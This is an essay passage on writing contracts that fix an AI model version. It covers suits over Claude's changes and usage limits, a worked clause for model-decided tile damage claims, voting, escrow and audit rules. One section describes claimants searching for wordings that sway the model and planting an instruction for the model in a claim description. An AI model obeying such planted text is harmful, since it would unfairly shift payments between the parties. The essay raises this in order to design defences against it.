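Anthropic had responded to the underlying complaints before Pascual sued. Many users suspected that it had weakened Claude to save money or to free computing power for its Mythos model. According to Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026), the company denied that computing limits or Mythos were the reason it changed Claude Code's default reasoning level.

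A contract that fixed only the weights wouldn't have helped Pascual, because none of the causes Anthropic identified changed the weights. He would have needed a promise that covered the default effort, the system prompt and the harness, or a promise about results.

Karl Kahn's complaint, filed on 14 June 2026, is about how much usage Anthropic's subscribers received. Anthropic advertised its Max 5x and Max 20x plans, at $100 and $200 a month, as giving five and twenty times more usage than the Pro plan. In July 2025 it emailed subscribers the weekly hours of Sonnet 4 that most of them could expect. *Kahn v Anthropic PBC* compares the figures for the three plans, which were 40 to 80 hours for Pro, 140 to 280 for Max 5x and 240 to 480 for Max 20x. By that measure, the two Max plans gave 3.5 and 6 times as much as Pro. Subscribers received only the email about their own plan, so none of them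 could work out these ratios alone.

Mealey's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic argued its terms clearly referred to additional use per session. Law360's *Anthropic Says It 'Never Promised' Fixed Claude Usage Rates* reports its argument that it had "never promised" fixed usage rates. Both sides' figures could be right, because a plan can allow twenty times as much use per session and still allow far less than twenty times as much per week. Kahn found that a fully used five-hour session could consume 15% of his weekly allowance, so about seven such sessions would exhaust it.

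*Anthropic Can't Ditch Ad Fight Over Claude Usage Rates* (Atkins, 2026) reports that in November a magistrate judge narrowed what appears to be this case but let it proceed. The judge found the advertising "plausibly misleading". At this stage a court asks only whether the allegations, if true, would support a claim, so nobody has yet decided whether Anthropic misled its customers.

The dispute arose because "20x more usage" had no stated unit or period. A clause promising "performance equivalent to GPT-5" would risk a similar dispute because the parties could disagree about which tasks, settings and months to compare.

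### Agreements that a model decides

In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association introduced an AI arbitrator for construction disputes argued only in documents. Because a human arbitrator reviews the AI's draft and issues the award, the exact version of the model matters less than it would if the model's answer were final.

Prediction markets, where people bet on future events, have a stronger reason to fix the model version. In July 2025, traders on Polymarket disagreed about whether an outfit worn by Volodymyr Zelensky counted as a suit, and holders of a crypto token called UMA settled the question by vote. Such voters may have their own bets on the outcome. A market could instead name a model to settle the question and publish its version and prompt before trading opens, so that everyone bets under the same rule.

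A smart contract, which is a program on a blockchain, can hold the money and pay it out automatically, but somebody still has to run the model. Blockchain programs can't normally call an outside service, so an intermediary called an oracle delivers the answer. The smart contract can check a signature or a proof, but it will pay on any answer that passes. Its designers should include a waiting period during which others can rerun the model and object.

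Contract writers should also check how long the model will be available, because if a market settles three years after it opens, the snapshot named as its judge could be gone by then.

### A worked clause

Suppose a tile maker supplies a chain of shops. The maker pays for tiles that break because of a defect or poor packing, and the shops pay for tiles that break after delivery. Most claims are worth a few hundred euros, too little to justify an expert's report, so the parties let a model classify them. They choose an open model with 32 billion parameters, which either side can rerun, and hire a host to serve it. The main terms could be:

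1. **Model.** The model is the one whose manifest has the SHA-256 root in Annex A. The manifest covers the weights, tokenizer, prompt, decoding settings, serving software, and the type and number of chips.
2. **Input.** The driver records the state of the wrapping at delivery. The shop enters the product code, the number of broken tiles, their position on the pallet and a description of up to 100 words. The host puts these fields into the prompt in the order shown in Annex B and adds nothing else.
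3. **Decision.** The host runs the model once and reads the log-probabilities of the labels MAKER and SHOP. The higher one decides the claim. If the lead is 0.10 or less, the adjuster named in Annex C decides.
4. **Evidence.** The host signs a record containing the exact input, both log-probabilities, the manifest root and the time. It sends the record to both parties the same day and keeps a copy for six years.
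5. **Tolerance.** Either party may rerun a claim on the reference setup within 30 days. The host's result stands if both log-probabilities are within 0.05 of the rerun.
6. **Changes.** The host gives 60 days' notice of any change to the manifest. The change takes effect after it passes the tests in Annex D and both parties sign the new root.
7. **Remedy.** If a result is outside the tolerance, the rerun decides the claim and the parties correct the payment. The host then reruns, at its own expense, every claim since the last one that passed a check. After three failures in a quarter, either party may replace the host.
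8. **Retirement.** An escrow agent, a neutral company that holds property for both sides, keeps a copy of every file in the manifest. If the host stops serving the model, the agent gives the files to a new host, and the adjuster decides claims in the meantime.

The required lead of 0.10 is twice the tolerance, because a rerun could lower the leading label's log-probability by up to 0.05 and raise the other's by as much. A label with a larger lead stays ahead. A claim that scores −0.40 for MAKER and −1.15 for SHOP has a lead of 0.75, so the maker pays. A claim that scores −0.68 and −0.74 has a lead of only 0.06, so it goes to the adjuster. The tolerance of 0.05 is invented; real parties would run a few hundred old claims on several trusted machines and set it above the largest difference they saw.

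The record has to contain the input itself, because nobody can recover a claim from its hash. The host's signature shows only what the host declared, so the parties should also rerun a random sample of claims. That is probably enough for these amounts. If a claim could be worth millions, the parties would want attestation or a proof before anyone paid.

For the acceptance tests in Annex D, the parties could take 400 old claims that two adjusters have labelled and keep half of them secret from the host. A new version has to agree with the adjusters about as often as the old one did. If the true rate of agreement is 90%, the rate measured on 400 claims will usually be within three percentage points of it, so the test can't reliably distinguish 90% from 89%.

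A new version can also shift who pays without changing overall accuracy. Suppose it changes 30 of the 400 labels, and 24 of those changes favour the maker. If each change were equally likely to favour either side, the probability of 24 or more favouring the maker would be less than one in a thousand. The shops would have good reason to refuse the new version, even if it were as accurate as the old one.

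### Voting measures repeatability

Some hosted models return no log-probabilities, so the parties can't tell how close a decision was. They can run each claim several times and take the majority. Suppose a single run departs from the model's usual answer with probability *p* = 0.03, independently of the other runs. A majority of five departs when at least three runs do:

10*p*<sup>3</sup>(1 − *p*)<sup>2</sup> + 5*p*<sup>4</sup>(1 − *p*) + *p*<sup>5</sup> ≈ 0.00026

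That is about 0.03%, or roughly one claim in 3,900. For five times the running cost, this seems like a bargain.

The improvement depends on every claim having the same 3% rate, but departures tend to occur on close calls. Suppose 92.5% of claims get the same answer on every run, while the other 7.5% depart from their usual answer 40% of the time. The average is still 3%, but a majority of five departs about 32% of the time on claims in the unstable group, so voting lowers the overall rate only to about 2.4%. The parties should therefore measure the rate claim by claim. They could also send any claim with a 3–2 vote to the adjuster.

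Voting also doesn't make the answers more accurate. If the model misclassifies hairline cracks from the kiln as damage that happened in the shop, all five runs will probably give the same wrong answer, and the unanimous vote will make it look more certain.

### Claims written to suit the model

When both parties can run the model, each can check the host. The shops can also use their copy to test a claim before submitting it. They could write 20 truthful descriptions of the same broken pallet, run them all and send the one that blames the maker. If each wording had a 10% chance of producing that answer, independently of the others, at least one would succeed with probability

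1 − 0.9<sup>20</sup> ≈ 0.88

The host would then run the right model on the right input, and every identity check would pass. A less honest shop could search for odd phrases that sway the model, or add an instruction for the model to the description.

Keeping the model secret would make this harder, but it would also stop the parties from checking the host. Access through an API doesn't prevent the search, although the provider's logs might reveal it. A better approach is to give the party that gains from a claim less control over the claim's wording. The contract could replace the free description with fixed codes, have the driver fill in the form, or let the maker add its own statement. The host could also pick one of several agreed prompts at random after the shop submits the claim. The shop would then need wording that works with most of the prompts, which is harder to find.

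A fixed model also keeps its faults, and a party that discovers one can exploit it until the contract changes. If the shops learn that the word "pallet" in a description makes the model find the maker at fault, they will use it in every claim. The contract needs a faster remedy than a new model, and could let either party send a whole category of claims to the adjuster once the model has made, say, ten clear errors of the same kind in it. Fixing the version for only one year at a time would also force the parties to review it annually.

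### A fixed version or a promise about results

The parties could leave the choice of model to the host and require results instead. The host might promise that its model's decisions will match the adjusters' on at least 90% of a fresh sample of claims every quarter. It could then fix faults and switch to better models without asking permission, and the contract would still apply after a model was retired. Such a promise also covers changes to prompts and software that nobody thought to list in a manifest.

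But the sample is expensive because people have to label it, and a quarterly test can't show whether the host handled a particular claim correctly. With 100 claims a quarter, a host whose true rate is exactly 90% would score below 90% almost half the time. The contract would have to allow for that, which would also make it easier for a slightly worse host to pass. A host that maintains its average accuracy can also still shift costs from one party to the other.

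For a customer-service chatbot, a promise about results is usually the better choice, because the customer cares about the quality of thousands of answers and rarely has to defend a particular one. In the tile contract, each answer affects how much one party pays the other, and both need to know the rule before a claim arises. Those parties should fix the version and use measured results to decide when to replace it. A customer who buys access to a closed model often can't get a fixed configuration at all, so a promise about results may be the only strong protection available.

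### When the model is retired

Ristea and Mavroudis recall that a small package called left-pad disappeared from npm, a public library of software, in 2016. Thousands of programs that depended on it could no longer be built. A contract that names a hosted model also depends on something that can be withdrawn, though the provider usually announces the withdrawal date in advance.

Escrow works well for open models. At 16 bits per parameter, the weights of the tile contract's model take up 64 GB, which fits on a cheap drive. The agent also needs the tokenizer, the prompt and the serving software. Once a year it should start the model from its own copy and rerun ten old claims, because a missing file might otherwise go unnoticed until the parties need it. The chips are a bigger problem, because in five years nobody may rent out the type listed in the manifest. A different type will give slightly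 different log-probabilities, so the parties would have to measure the tolerance again.

A provider of a closed model is unlikely to hand its weights to an escrow agent. A contract should depend on dedicated capacity after a shutdown only if the provider has agreed to it in writing. Without such an agreement, the contract can end before the shutdown date, or it can name a successor that must pass the acceptance tests, with the adjuster as a fallback. OpenAI gave three months' notice for its last GPT-4o snapshots. With that much notice, a customer who needs a month to label test claims and 60 days for notice under the tile contract would have no time left to fix a failed test.

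The parties should also settle old disputes before the provider shuts down a closed model. Afterwards they will still have the signed records, but nobody will be able to rerun the model to check a claim.

### Auditors and regulators

An auditor wants the evaluated model to be the one the public uses. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage and colleagues, January 2026) proposes four levels of assurance for outside audits of AI companies, ranging from an audit of a system over a limited period to continuous verification that should withstand deception. The result of a time-limited audit applies to later users only if the configuration stays the same or somebody tracks the changes.

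A contract between the company and the auditor can require the auditor to state in its report the manifest root of the system it tested. The company would promise to notify the auditor before the root changes, and to let the auditor check a random sample of the replies sent to customers against the root. When the root changes, the auditor would repeat the tests that the change could affect, and mark the old report as applying only to the old root.

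The legal test is generally whether a change is significant, regardless of whether a hash has changed. The EU AI Act requires a new conformity assessment when a provider substantially modifies a high-risk system. It defines a substantial modification as a change after release that the provider didn't foresee or plan in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. For systems that keep learning, changes that the provider set out in advance don't count as substantial modifications. A provider may therefore be able to change the weights without a new assessment, but may need one after adding an unplanned system prompt that changes the system's purpose.

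Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model takes on a provider's duties, as a rule of thumb, if the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Writing a new system prompt uses no training compute, so it falls below this threshold however much it changes the answers.

California's SB 53 requires developers of the largest models to publish a transparency report before or when they release a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. Separately, large developers must give a written justification for material changes to their published safety frameworks. Ristea and Mavroudis conflate these duties when they describe the law as requiring developers to disclose and justify any substantial modification to their systems. A large developer's framework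 must also explain how it decides when a model has changed enough to need a new report. The law does not require a hash or any other means for an outsider to match the report to the running service.

Contract drafters could copy a procedure used by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A company seeking approval for medical software can submit a predetermined change control plan, in which it describes the changes it expects to make and how it will carry out and test each one, and assesses their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application, provided it follows the plan. Any other significant change needs the FDA's review.

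The tile contract could use the same method to avoid a full round of tests for every security update. The parties could agree in advance that the host may update the serving software if the results for 200 old claims stay within the tolerance, while new weights always need both signatures. This works only if the host controls when its software and model change. A medical company that calls someone else's model through an alias can't promise the FDA to test each change first, because the provider can point the alias to a new model before the company has tested it.
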